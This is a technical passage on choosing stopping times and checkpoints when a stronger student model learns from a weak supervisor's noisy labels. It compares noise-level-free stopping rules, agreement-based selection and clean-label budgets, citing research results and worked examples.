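Let w_t be the student's weights after training time t, m_t the misfit to the training labels, n the number of examples, and d the effective number of fitted parameters. For a ridge penalty of strength α, 1/α replaces t.

- Quasi-optimality minimizes t · ‖dw_t/dt‖, the change in the weights when training time grows by a small percentage. With checkpoints at t = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the developer picks the one that differs least from the next. The weights change a lot while the student is learning the truth and again when it absorbs noise, so the rule looks for a quiet period in between.
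- The Hanke–Raus rule minimizes √t · m_t. Label noise of size δ can move the weights by at most a constant times δ√t, and the rule puts the misfit in place of δ. It assumes that the misfit levels off near δ.
- The L-curve criterion minimizes ‖w_t‖ · m_t. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the size of the weights against the misfit often looks like a letter L, and the criterion looks for the corner. It assumes that the weights start growing sharply when the misfit stops falling.
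- Generalized cross-validation, described earlier, minimizes m_t / (1 − d/n). It assumes that the label errors are independent and equally variable.
- Stein's unbiased risk estimate minimizes m_t² − σ² + 2σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label errors. If those errors are independent and Gaussian, this equals the student's squared prediction error on average. The last term is twice the overlap between the student's errors and the training labels' errors.

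Stein's estimate needs a noise level, so it counts as noise-level-free only if the developer can estimate σ² from the data. The rules' names also vary between papers. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (Kindermann and Raik, 2018) calls the second rule the heuristic discrepancy rule and uses "Hanke–Raus" for a related rule that solves the ridge problem twice.

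### What the rules choose in the two-component example

The next table uses the same two cases as the discussion of the discrepancy principle. The student learns the error slowly if the truth is (1, 0) and quickly if it is (0.5, 0.5), but each rule stops at the same time in both cases because the labels are the same. The results for the last two rules are for 10,000 examples, and Stein's estimate uses the correct total error of 0.25.

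| Rule | Stopping time | Clean risk if the error is learned slowly | Clean risk if the error is learned quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-optimality, change in weights | 2.4 | 0.020 | 0.322 |
| Quasi-optimality, change in predictions | 4.3 | 0.031 | 0.342 |
| Hanke–Raus | no minimum during training | – | – |
| L-curve | no minimum during training | – | – |
| Generalized cross-validation | never | 0.250 | 0.250 |
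| Stein's estimate | 92 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Quasi-optimality does very well when the student learns the error slowly. The version that tracks weights comes close to the lowest possible clean risk of 0.0185, without any information about the error. But when the student learns the error quickly, both versions produce a student worse than its supervisor. Neither version would change its stopping time if the labels were entirely correct, and the version that tracks predictions would then leave a clean risk of 0.106 instead of zero.

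Even the good result depends on the range of training times the developer searches. The quantity t · ‖ds_t/dt‖ is zero before training starts and approaches zero again as training ends, so the value at t = 4.3 is the lowest only if the search is limited to times between about 0.2 and 17. Without those limits, the rule would keep either the untrained student or a copy of the supervisor. If the student learns both components at rate 1, the quantity rises until t = 1 and falls from then on, so it has no local minimum between the start and end of training.

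The Hanke–Raus rule fails here because the error is large. If the error in the second component were 0.2 instead of 0.5, √t · m_t would have a shallow dip at t = 3.4, where the clean risk is only about 1% above its minimum. Generalized cross-validation and Stein's estimate fail because they assume that the error is independent from one example to the next. All of the error here lies in the two components that the student can learn, whereas only about 2/10,000 of it would if it were independent.

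### How irregular the errors have to be

For ridge regression, Kindermann and Raik give conditions on the error under which these rules converge. Let e_λ be the size of the error in the component with rate λ. For quasi-optimality, some constant C must satisfy

α² · Σ e_λ²/λ (over λ ≥ α) ≤ C · Σ λe_λ² (over λ ≤ α)

for every penalty α in the search range. The left side measures the error in components that the student learns quickly, and the right side measures the error in those it learns slowly. The condition therefore requires that wherever the developer draws the line between fast and slow components, a fair amount of the error is on the slow side.

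The change in the solution can be much smaller than the error in it. Quasi-optimality does not detect noise that has already entered the solution and stopped growing, because that noise causes no further change. Kindermann and Raik prove that, under the condition, the change caused by noise is at least a fixed fraction of the total error it causes.

Kindermann and Raik work through a case in which the rate of the ith component falls as 1/i^γ and the squared error in it as 1/i^β. The condition holds if β is less than γ + 1. If γ = 2, the squared error must fall more slowly than 1/i³. White noise is equally strong in every component, so it has β = 0 and easily meets the condition. They summarize the condition as a requirement that the noise not be too regular.

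The same threshold separates noise from signal. In this example, the student can represent a function with weights of finite size only if the function's squared components fall faster than 1/i³. More generally, in a problem with infinitely many components, the condition fails for every error that the student can represent exactly. As α shrinks, the left side of the inequality shrinks in proportion to α², but the right side shrinks faster, so no constant C is large enough.

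A supervisor's systematic error, such as a habit of accepting long answers, is often of this kind. The condition may hold for the random part of the error and fail for the systematic part. In the two-component example, for all penalties between 0.1 and 1, the condition holds if the error is in the slow component and fails if it is in the fast one.

Meeting the noise condition guarantees convergence, but not at the best rate. Under the earlier source condition with ν = 1, the best possible bound on the error in the weights shrinks as δ^(1/2), while the guarantee for quasi-optimality shrinks only as δ^(1/4). Making the noise 10,000 times smaller would divide the first bound by 100 and the second by 10. To reach the best rate, Kindermann and Raik must also assume a limit on how much of the truth lies in the slow components compared with the fast ones, which the discrepancy principle does not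 require.

Hanke and Raus originally used a different requirement, that a fixed share of the error lies outside anything the model can produce. Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation*, point out that this cannot hold if the model can come arbitrarily close to any data. A large network that can fit any set of labels is such a model. Kindermann and Raik replace the requirement with conditions that also cover other penalties, such as those that favour solutions with few nonzero weights.

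The same paper quotes an error bound for the Hanke–Raus rule. The bound needs no condition on the noise, but it contains the factor 1 + (δ/m)², where m is the misfit at the chosen penalty. If m is one tenth of δ, the factor is 101 and the bound is too loose to be useful. A developer who doesn't know δ can't check for this.

### When the noise reveals its own size

If the errors are white noise, a single dataset can be enough to estimate the noise level. Suppose there are 10,000 components and the truth lies almost entirely in the first 100. The other 9,900 then contain little except noise, and if the noise is Gaussian, the average of their squares estimates its variance σ² to within about 1.4%.

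Jahn (2022), in *Noise Level Free Regularisation of General Linear Inverse Problems*, turned this idea into a proof. His rule is a version of Hanke–Raus for spectral cut-off, with k as the number of components kept. For the first m components, it chooses the k that minimizes

(1/σ_k) · √(sum of the squared data in components k to m),

where σ_k is the factor by which measurement damps component k. It allows k to be at most m/2, so that at least half of the components serve only as a check. It repeats this for every m and keeps the largest k. Jahn proved that the result converges in probability to the true solution for any white noise, Gaussian or not, with no knowledge of its size. Bakushinskii's theorem therefore doesn't apply to white noise.

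Rare failures can still be severe. In Jahn's counterexample, where the true solution is zero and the damping is exponential, the average squared error is at least 1/(4δ), which grows without limit as the noise shrinks. For power-law damping, he showed that the rule's error is very likely to be within a constant factor of the best cut-off's, but only for true solutions whose components follow a regular pattern. If a long run of near-zero components is followed by larger ones, the rule may cut off the signal at the gap.

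With a weak supervisor, the faint components may contain the random errors but little of the systematic error. An estimate of δ from those components would then be too low, as it is when the developer estimates δ by asking one supervisor the same questions repeatedly.

Some of these rules are unreliable even for independent Gaussian noise of known variance. In *Risk Estimators for Choosing Regularization Parameters in Ill-Posed Problems*, Lucka, Proksch and colleagues (2017) compared the discrepancy principle with two versions of Stein's estimate, one for the error in predictions, as in the formula above, and one for the error in the recovered cause. Their test problem was to recover four sharp spikes from a blurred signal. They varied the blur and the number of measurements so that the ratio between the least and most damped components ranged from 1.27 to 37 million.

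Earlier studies mostly used mildly damped problems and a single sample of noise, and found that Stein's estimate worked reasonably well. Lucka and colleagues found the same for mild damping. But with stronger damping, the version of Stein's estimate for the recovered cause often chose an extremely small penalty, which ruined the solution. The version for predictions had similar but less severe problems. The discrepancy principle usually chose a penalty somewhat larger than the best one, but its solutions were dependable.

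This may be because the formula for the recovered cause divides the squared noise in each component by the square of that component's damping factor. With 64 measurements and moderate blur, the weakest component is damped 642 times more than the strongest, so its noise counts about 410,000 times as much. Chance fluctuations in a few faint components can then determine the choice. A developer who only needs predictions avoids this weighting but still has to supply σ².

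### Counting changed predictions during training

Rules designed for neural networks rely on how networks behave when they start to fit wrong labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduced a rule called Label Wave. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and stops training at the first minimum of that average, using a patience setting to ignore brief fluctuations. The count doesn't use the labels, although training does.

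Yuan and colleagues based the rule on behavior they saw in image classifiers. While a network learns simple patterns that fit most of the correct labels, its predictions become more stable. When it starts to fit the wrong labels, it also changes its predictions for many correctly labelled examples, so the count rises. Later, the network memorizes individual examples, and its predictions stabilize again. Test accuracy tended to peak near the first minimum of the count.

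The table shows test accuracy for ordinary training with 40% of the labels wrong. With image-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image's features. The holdout method sets aside 10% of the noisy examples for validation.

| Dataset and noise | Noisy holdout | Label Wave | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 79.9% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 78.0% | 80.5% | 80.9% |
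| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 48.4% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 42.6% | 44.9% | 45.2% |

Label Wave came within half a point of the best epoch in all four cases. It did the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with about 40% human labelling errors, and on Clothing1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs with real label noise.

Label Wave's advantage over holdout comes partly from having more training data, since it doesn't set any aside. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, reducing the holdout set from 30% to 5% of the data raised the holdout method's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.3%. To separate this effect from the quality of the stopping criteria, Yuan and colleagues computed both criteria on sets of the same size and found that prediction changes ranked the checkpoints more accurately.

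They warn that the rule doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, or when strong regularization prevents the unstable stage. In those cases the count may have no useful minimum, but early stopping may not be needed.

A student that learns its supervisor's systematic errors may not go through an unstable stage. In the two-component example, the predictions change more and more slowly throughout training, so their speed has no minimum. The student picks up the errors gradually, without disturbing what it has already learned. In a classifier, the number of changed predictions could still rise if the student first learned the task and later adopted many of the supervisor's wrong answers at about the same time. This might have happened to Burns and colleagues' students, whose true accuracy often rose and then fell within one epoch. A developer could check by comparing predictions between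 checkpoints on a fixed set of inputs, but nobody appears to have tried this in weak-to-strong training.

Even a clear rise in the number of changed answers would be hard to interpret. A student could change its answer on 100 of 1,000 questions because it is copying the supervisor's errors or because it has just learned a difficult part of the task. Stopping would be right only in the first case.

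### Agreement between models trained on separate halves

Another approach is to compare two copies of a model trained on different examples. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) defines a model's expressed information at an input as the entropy of its prediction there when the training sample varies. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction, and large if the prediction depends on which examples, and which wrong labels, the model was trained on. The developer splits the noisy data in half, trains a copy of each candidate on each half, and chooses the candidate whose copies disagree least on unlabelled inputs.

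The justification assumes that the prediction each candidate makes most often across many possible training samples is correct for every input. On a yes-or-no task with symmetric noise, a candidate's excess error is then proportional to how often a single trained copy disagrees with that prediction, a rate that can be measured without labels.

Nikolaou tested the rule on 15 datasets with three kinds of artificial label noise and five random seeds each, or 225 cases in total. The six candidates included a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, all set up to fit their training labels completely. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen candidate's clean test error was than the best candidate's. The last column compares computing time with that of a single holdout split.

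| Selection method | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent | Input-dependent | All cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy holdout, 20% of the data | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| Agreement between two halves | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Agreement among five overlapping folds | 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 5.1 |
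| Two halves plus consensus | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2.4 |

Agreement between halves had 60% less excess error than noisy holdout. Its excess error was about the same as that of five-fold cross-validation, with a quarter of the compute. It also did better than two-fold cross-validation, which uses the same trained models, so the disagreement between those models was a better guide than their accuracy on held-out noisy labels.

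The rule did worse when it used agreement among five models instead of two, at least under the two less regular kinds of noise. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share most of their training examples, including mislabeled ones, and tend to make the same mistakes near those. The rule treats these shared mistakes as agreement, so it doesn't count them.

Class-dependent noise causes a similar problem even when the halves have no examples in common. With the earlier error rates of 40% on true "yes" cases and 10% on true "no" cases, a model that fits the labels well will answer "yes" only where the true probability of "yes" is above 80%, instead of 50%. This shifts the threshold in the same way for every copy of every candidate, so checking whether the copies agree won't reveal the mistake.

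The consensus method in the last row adds a check for mistakes that are peculiar to one candidate. Let D be how often a candidate's most common prediction differs from the majority vote of all the candidates, π how often a single copy departs from its own most common prediction, and K the number of classes. The method chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

D + π · (1 − K·D/(K − 1)).

If the majority vote were always right, D would be the candidate's own bias. Nikolaou notes that the agreement rule, the consensus method and noisy validation all cannot detect a bias shared by every candidate. For asymmetric noise, he suggests estimating the noise-transition matrix by comparing the consensus with the noisy labels, and switching to corrected cross-validation if the matrix is clearly asymmetric.

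Agreement is also misleading when some candidates under-fit, because copies of a model that learns little from its data will agree whatever they were trained on. When Nikolaou added simpler and more heavily regularized models, bringing the total to 19 candidates, the agreement rule's excess error rose to 7.5 points, compared with 3.3 for noisy holdout and 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation.

Two students that start from the same pretrained weights agree perfectly before training, so a stopping rule that minimizes their disagreement would keep the untrained model. The developer would have to set a minimum training time, as with quasi-optimality. After that point, disagreement might be informative if the label errors are random. In one of Nikolaou's experiments, a boosted model trained on randomly corrupted labels was best after 15 rounds. By round 200, its excess error had risen from 0.011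 to 0.050 and its expressed information from 0.09 to 0.35 bits.

Systematic errors defeat the rule in a more basic way, because students trained on two halves labelled by the same supervisor learn the same mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions. Two students that copy it exactly will agree on every question and be right on 70%. Now suppose two better students each avoid half of the supervisor's errors and are otherwise right. Each is right on 85% of questions, but if their mistakes are independent within the 30% that the supervisor gets wrong, they disagree on 15% of all questions. The agreement rule would select the students with 70% accuracy.

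The extra checks don't help if most of the candidates have copied the supervisor. The majority vote then repeats the supervisor's errors, and the better students lose points for differing from the vote. The vote would also agree almost completely with the weak labels, so the estimated noise-transition matrix would make those labels look nearly perfect.

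## How far do a few trusted labels go?

The rules so far depend on assumptions about the supervisor's errors that we cannot confirm with weak labels. Clean labels can replace those assumptions, and choosing between two finished checkpoints requires surprisingly few of them.

### The one number that only clean labels supply

Let a and b be the predictions of two checkpoints. Expanding the squares gives the difference between their clean risks:

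E[(a − f)²] − E[(b − f)²] = E[a²] − E[b²] − 2E[f(a − b)].

The first two terms on the right depend only on the predictions, so the developer can measure them on unlabelled inputs. Only the last term depends on the true labels. It is a single number regardless of the student's size, and inputs on which the checkpoints agree contribute nothing to it.

In the two-component example, let a be the checkpoint at t = 2.7 and b the one at t = 10. The first two terms add up to −0.216. If the second component is the supervisor's error, the last term adds 0.134, so a is better by about 0.08. If the second component is true, the last term adds 0.332, so b is better by about 0.12. A developer who uses weak labels in place of f will always conclude that b is better, even when the second component is the supervisor's error.

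To estimate the missing term, the developer can collect clean labels for a random sample of inputs and average the product of each label and (a − b). It usually helps to subtract the weak label first, averaging (clean label − weak label) · (a − b) over the sample and then adding E[g(a − b)], which needs only weak labels. The developer then uses the clean labels only to estimate the supervisor's errors where the checkpoints differ, so the estimate is more precise if those errors are small compared with the labels.

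Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive the same identity for a related problem, in which several weak supervisors label the data and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each. They prove that unlabelled data cannot settle the matter, using two imaginary worlds. Three independent coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, describe every input. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns to predict 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The truth is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The clean risks are:

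| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without clean labels, the developer observes the same things in both worlds, but the right decisions are opposite. In world A, the first student is better than the second but worse than its own supervisor. In world B, both comparisons reverse. Without clean labels, any method for predicting whether a student will beat its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The safest choice is to weight the supervisors equally, which gives a clean risk of 2.25 in either world, while the best weights for each world give 2.

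The two supervisors visibly disagree, but that isn't enough, because the best weights also depend on the error they have in common.

The identity holds for any two sets of predictions under squared loss, because deriving it only requires expanding squares. It therefore applies to two checkpoints, although Li and Cai did not study stopping times. Their theorems are narrower because they assume that all the supervisors teach one linear learner, whose stopping time and penalty do not depend on the labels. Their experiments use synthetic data.

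In that setting, a few hundred clean labels can be enough to choose the weights well. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected excess clean risk from choosing the weights is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² bounds the mean squared size of a clean label at any input. For five supervisors, 200 clean labels and v² = 1, the bound is 0.02. It does not depend on the size of the student. The number of labels needed to decide whether a student beats its supervisor is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the difference in clean risk, so detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many labels.

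Extra assumptions can reduce the number of trusted labels needed. With at least three supervisors, Li and Cai consider the case where each supervisor's errors are unrelated to the predictions of students trained by the others. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed for the weights except one common factor, and the number of trusted labels needed to estimate that factor doesn't grow with the number of supervisors. But the developer cannot check this assumption on unlabelled data, and supervisors that make the same mistakes would probably violate it.

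### Two label budgets

A developer can spend clean labels on measuring the supervisor's error rate, which the discrepancy principle requires, or on comparing checkpoints directly.

For an error rate p, a random sample that gives a margin of ±w at 95% confidence needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/w²

labels. If the supervisor is wrong 25% of the time and the developer wants to know this to within 5 points, n is about 290. A margin of 2.5 points takes about 1,150. Even a perfect estimate would not show which of two checkpoints is more accurate.

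Comparing two checkpoints directly avoids this problem. On a yes-or-no task, checkpoints that agree on an input are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. If one checkpoint is right on a share q of the disagreements, its lead in accuracy is (2q − 1) times the disagreement rate. For example, if the two disagree on 10% of inputs and one is right on 60% of those, it leads by 2 percentage points.

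To detect the lead, the developer tests whether q differs from one half. At 5% significance and 80% power, this takes

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q)))/(q − 0.5)]²

labels on disagreements, which is about 195 for q = 0.6. If the developer labels random inputs instead, nine in ten of the labels fall where the checkpoints agree, so the same test takes about 1,950. The table shows other cases with 10% disagreement.

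| Better checkpoint right on | Lead in accuracy | Labels on disagreements | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 point | 780 | 7,800 |
| 60% | 2 points | 195 | 1,950 |
| 65% | 3 points | 85 | 850 |
| 75% | 5 points | 29 | 290 |

In the weak-to-strong experiments, stopping on weak labels lost about 10 points of PGR, which is 3 points of accuracy with the 30-point gap used earlier. If the two checkpoints disagreed on a tenth of inputs, about 85 clean labels on those inputs would be enough to detect the loss.

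A developer who only needs to pick a checkpoint needs fewer labels than these, since picking doesn't require statistical significance. With q = 0.6, choosing whichever checkpoint is right more often on 50 examples where the two disagree gives the better one about 92% of the time.

The labelling task may also be simpler than it looks. If the student's later checkpoint gives the supervisor's answer on every question where it differs from the earlier one, the expert only needs to check whether the supervisor is right on those questions.

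### Comparing many checkpoints

A training run usually produces more than two candidate checkpoints. If a developer tests 19 checkpoints against a twentieth, each test adds another chance of a false result. Dividing the 5% significance level among the 19 tests raises the requirement from 195 to about 370 disagreements per pair. The same trusted labels on randomly chosen examples can be used for every comparison, so about 3,700 labels would be enough for all 19 if each pair disagrees on 10% of examples.

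This correction is too cautious when the comparisons resemble each other, as they do for neighbouring checkpoints. Li and Cai simulated how many clean labels were needed to decide correctly, in at least 90% of trials, whether the student would beat its supervisor in every one of m comparisons. When the comparisons were copies of each other, 100 to 110 labels were enough for any m from 2 to 256. When they were independent, the number rose from 175 for m = 2 to 749 for m = 256, about four times as many labels for 128 times as many comparisons. Checkpoints from one run probably fall between these extremes, and a developer can further reduce the number of labels needed by keeping only a few widely spaced checkpoints.

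The choice of inputs matters too. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, developed a method called Model Selector for finding the best of many trained classifiers with few labels. It works as follows:

1. Treat every classifier as equally likely to be the best.
2. Find the unlabelled input whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which one is best, and have an expert label it.
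3. Multiply the probability of each classifier that got the input right by 1 − ε, and that of each one that got it wrong by ε, where ε is an assumed error rate for the best classifier. Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the labels run out, then keep the classifier with the highest accuracy on the labelled inputs.

With ε = 0.1, answering one example correctly multiplies a classifier's odds by nine relative to a classifier that answers it wrongly. Okanovic and colleagues found that this could put too much weight on a few labels, and that a larger ε worked better.

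In tests of over 1,500 classifiers on 16 datasets, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best classifier, and up to 72% fewer to find one within a percentage point of its accuracy. The candidates were separate pretrained models, which are likely to differ more than the checkpoints of one run. With two candidates and yes-or-no answers, the method amounts to labelling the examples on which the candidates disagree.

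### Should the clean labels go into training instead?

Every clean label that a developer uses for validation is one that the student could have learned from. The case for validation is that choosing among a few students means estimating a few numbers, while training a student means estimating many. In a simplified Gaussian model, Li and Cai put the point where the advantage of choosing ends near

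n ≈ σ²(d − k)/R,

where σ² is the noise in the clean labels, d the effective number of directions the student has to learn, k the number of differences between candidates, and R the excess risk that remains after the best weighting of the weakly trained candidates. With σ² = 1, k = 1 and R = 0.1, that point is about 5,000 labels for d = 500 but only 190 for d = 20. Good pretraining plausibly makes d small, which favours training on the clean labels.

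The best-known evidence for training on them comes from *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which re-examined five methods for learning from weak labels on eight English-language datasets. The weak labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matches, and the student was RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards. When Zhu and colleagues used clean validation labels to choose the stopping time and other settings, every method improved on the weak labels. With weak validation labels, the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with randomly picked settings. Weak validation did worse here than in the weak-to-strong experiments, perhaps because a network can learn keyword rules so easily.

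Validation needed few clean labels, and the benefit usually levelled off at around 30 per class. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, a weakly supervised method that used the clean labels for validation, did better than plain fine-tuning on the clean examples alone. From about 10 per class, fine-tuning usually did better. Exceptions included a news-topic dataset, where COSINE still beat LoRA fine-tuning by about one point at 20 per class, and a task of finding names in text, where fine-tuning needed 400 sentences to catch up.

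Fine-tuning on clean labels also made the stopping time less important. Zhu and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps, although the training loss usually converged within 300, and found that the extra steps did no harm.

They then trained on the weak labels, followed by the clean ones. This matched or beat the more elaborate methods, but with 50 clean examples per class, the weak stage added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. Clean labels that contradicted the weak ones were especially useful, and results fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. This suggests that the second stage works by correcting the supervisor's particular mistakes.

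Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy, since most had few classes and needed no expertise, and that some of the labelling rules were poor. They built a benchmark of harder tasks and measured how many clean labels it took for training on those alone to match methods that also used weak labels. On four of six older datasets, the number was under 200. It was over 1,000 on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' queries into 77 kinds, and on a set of product reviews with 31 categories. On ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins, rewriting some of the rules with expert advice raised the number from about 800 to 1,600 when performance was measured by F1 score.

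The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 classes is 13 per class, close to the 10 at which Zhu and colleagues found that clean training began to perform better. ChemProt is a clearer exception, at 160 labels per class, though the advantage of adding weak training was small well before that. With 100 clean labels, accuracy was 62.5% for weak training followed by clean training and 50.4% for clean training alone. With 803, the figures were 77.8% and 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues used clean validation labels to stop the weak stage, so their results show that weak labels can be valuable to a developer who also has clean ones, but not that weak labels are enough for validation.

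Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran an experiment closer to the weak-to-strong setting in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They asked how to divide a fixed labelling budget between weak and clean labels. Qwen-1.5 0.5B supplied the weak labels, and Llama 3 8B trained on those and then on clean ones. They included validation labels in the cost and assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a clean one.

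| Budget, in clean labels | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

More capable students needed fewer clean labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 clean examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. Ten were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92%. This strengthens the case for training on clean labels wherever people can provide them. But Mallen and Belrose used weak validation labels to decide when to stop the weak stage, so their experiment doesn't measure how much a few clean labels would have helped with that decision.

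*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, May 2026) examines the point at which weak labels become harmful. BiomedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, labelled images, and smaller networks learned from a mixture of its labels and experts' labels. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for detecting cancer in tissue images.

| Clean labels | Clean labels only | With 50,000 weak labels added |
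|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

Weak labels stopped helping at about 100 clean labels on this task, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. This was due more to the kind of error in the weak labels than to how often they were wrong. Xu and colleagues replaced BiomedCLIP's labels for the tissue images with labels that were wrong equally often but at random. With 1,000 clean labels, the AUC was then 0.958, which was higher than with clean labels alone, whereas BiomedCLIP's systematic errors made it lower. On the chest X-rays, random errors did more damage than systematic ones, because the false positives from random flips outnumbered the true cases of rare diseases.

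Xu and colleagues weighted every label equally in the training loss, so 1,000 clean labels among 50,000 weak ones had only 2% of the weight. A developer who trains on the clean labels last, as Zhu and colleagues did, might not see the same harm.

Xu and colleagues used their results to develop a rule for deciding whether to add weak labels, based on clean validation labels. The rule is to train one student on the clean labels alone and another mostly on weak labels, and to add weak labels only if the second student has the higher validation AUC. It was right in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear. With only 10 or 20 clean labels, however, repeated runs sometimes led to different decisions. The average score can also rise while performance on one class gets worse. With 50 clean labels, weak labels raised the average AUC on the chest X-rays by 0.09 but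 made the student worse at recognizing healthy patients.

If a developer has only a handful of clean labels per class, they are better used for validation than for training. A developer with more should usually train on most of them after the weak stage and keep some back for choosing checkpoints and measuring the final student's accuracy, since accuracy can't be measured fairly on examples the student has trained on.

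### When only easy cases have clean labels

All these budgets assume that experts can label any input the developer picks. In the cases that motivate weak-to-strong training, people can check easy answers but not hard ones. Collecting more labels on easy inputs doesn't make up for this, because the missing term E[f(a − b)] averages over both easy and hard inputs, and those labels measure only the easy part.

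The following invented example shows how this can reverse the choice. Easy cases make up 60% of the task.

| | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 95% | 60% | 81% |
| Early checkpoint | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| Late checkpoint | 94% | 65% | 82.4% |

The late checkpoint has copied more from its supervisor. This helps on easy cases, where the supervisor is nearly always right, and hurts on hard ones. A developer with clean labels for easy cases would choose the late checkpoint, and collecting more of those labels would increase their confidence in it. They would also estimate the supervisor's error rate at 5% when it is 19%, so they would train for too long if they used the discrepancy principle.

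Rare kinds of input cause a milder version of the problem even when experts can label everything. A type of question that makes up 0.5% of inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200. In Li and Cai's analysis, the excess risk from such gaps shrinks as the sample grows, because the sample eventually covers the rare type. A larger sample still won't cover hard cases that experts can't label.

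Experiments on training give some reason to expect that gains on easy cases won't carry over to hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks, and sorted each benchmark into ten levels. They fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to their training data. They improved less as the gap grew, and sometimes did worse than before training. Earlier work had found that training on easy examples prepares models for hard tasks almost as well as training on hard examples, but Kordi and colleagues point out that those studies used two or three broad levels, often based on human ratings.

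Those ratings had little to do with how difficult the questions were for models. This matters for choosing validation data, because the useful distinction is between cases where the supervisor is reliable and cases where it isn't. A human supervisor rarely makes errors on questions that people find easy, but a small model may still make many, so those questions would be a better guide when the supervisor is a small model. Kordi and colleagues studied training, not the choice of checkpoints, so this is an inference from their results.

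*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing selection on easy cases. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to judge whether statements were true. One method combined 128 or 256 probes and weighted each by its AUC on an easy labelled dataset of number comparisons. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The paper then applied this and other methods to harder material, including maths solutions, political claims and computer commands that might be malicious.

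No method was reliable on all the tests. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the maths problems included a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Easy labels helped in some cases. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the number comparisons detected malicious commands with an AUC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 after seeing almost only safe examples. The same approach reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer without true labels for the hard task may not notice such a failure until it does serious damage. They did not test weak-to-strong fine-tuning.

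A developer who has trusted labels only for easy cases can sort those cases by difficulty and check whether the late checkpoint's lead over the earlier one shrinks as they get harder. If it does, the late checkpoint may do worse than the earlier one on harder cases that nobody has checked. A steady lead is weak evidence that the late checkpoint is better on those cases, because the supervisor's errors may begin just where people stop being able to check.

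A few expert labels on hard cases would be far more useful. If the two checkpoints in the example disagree on 20% of hard cases, then the early one is right on three quarters of those, and about 30 expert labels would be enough to detect its advantage. Each label might take a specialist days of work, but 30 could be feasible for a model that people will rely on for hard cases.
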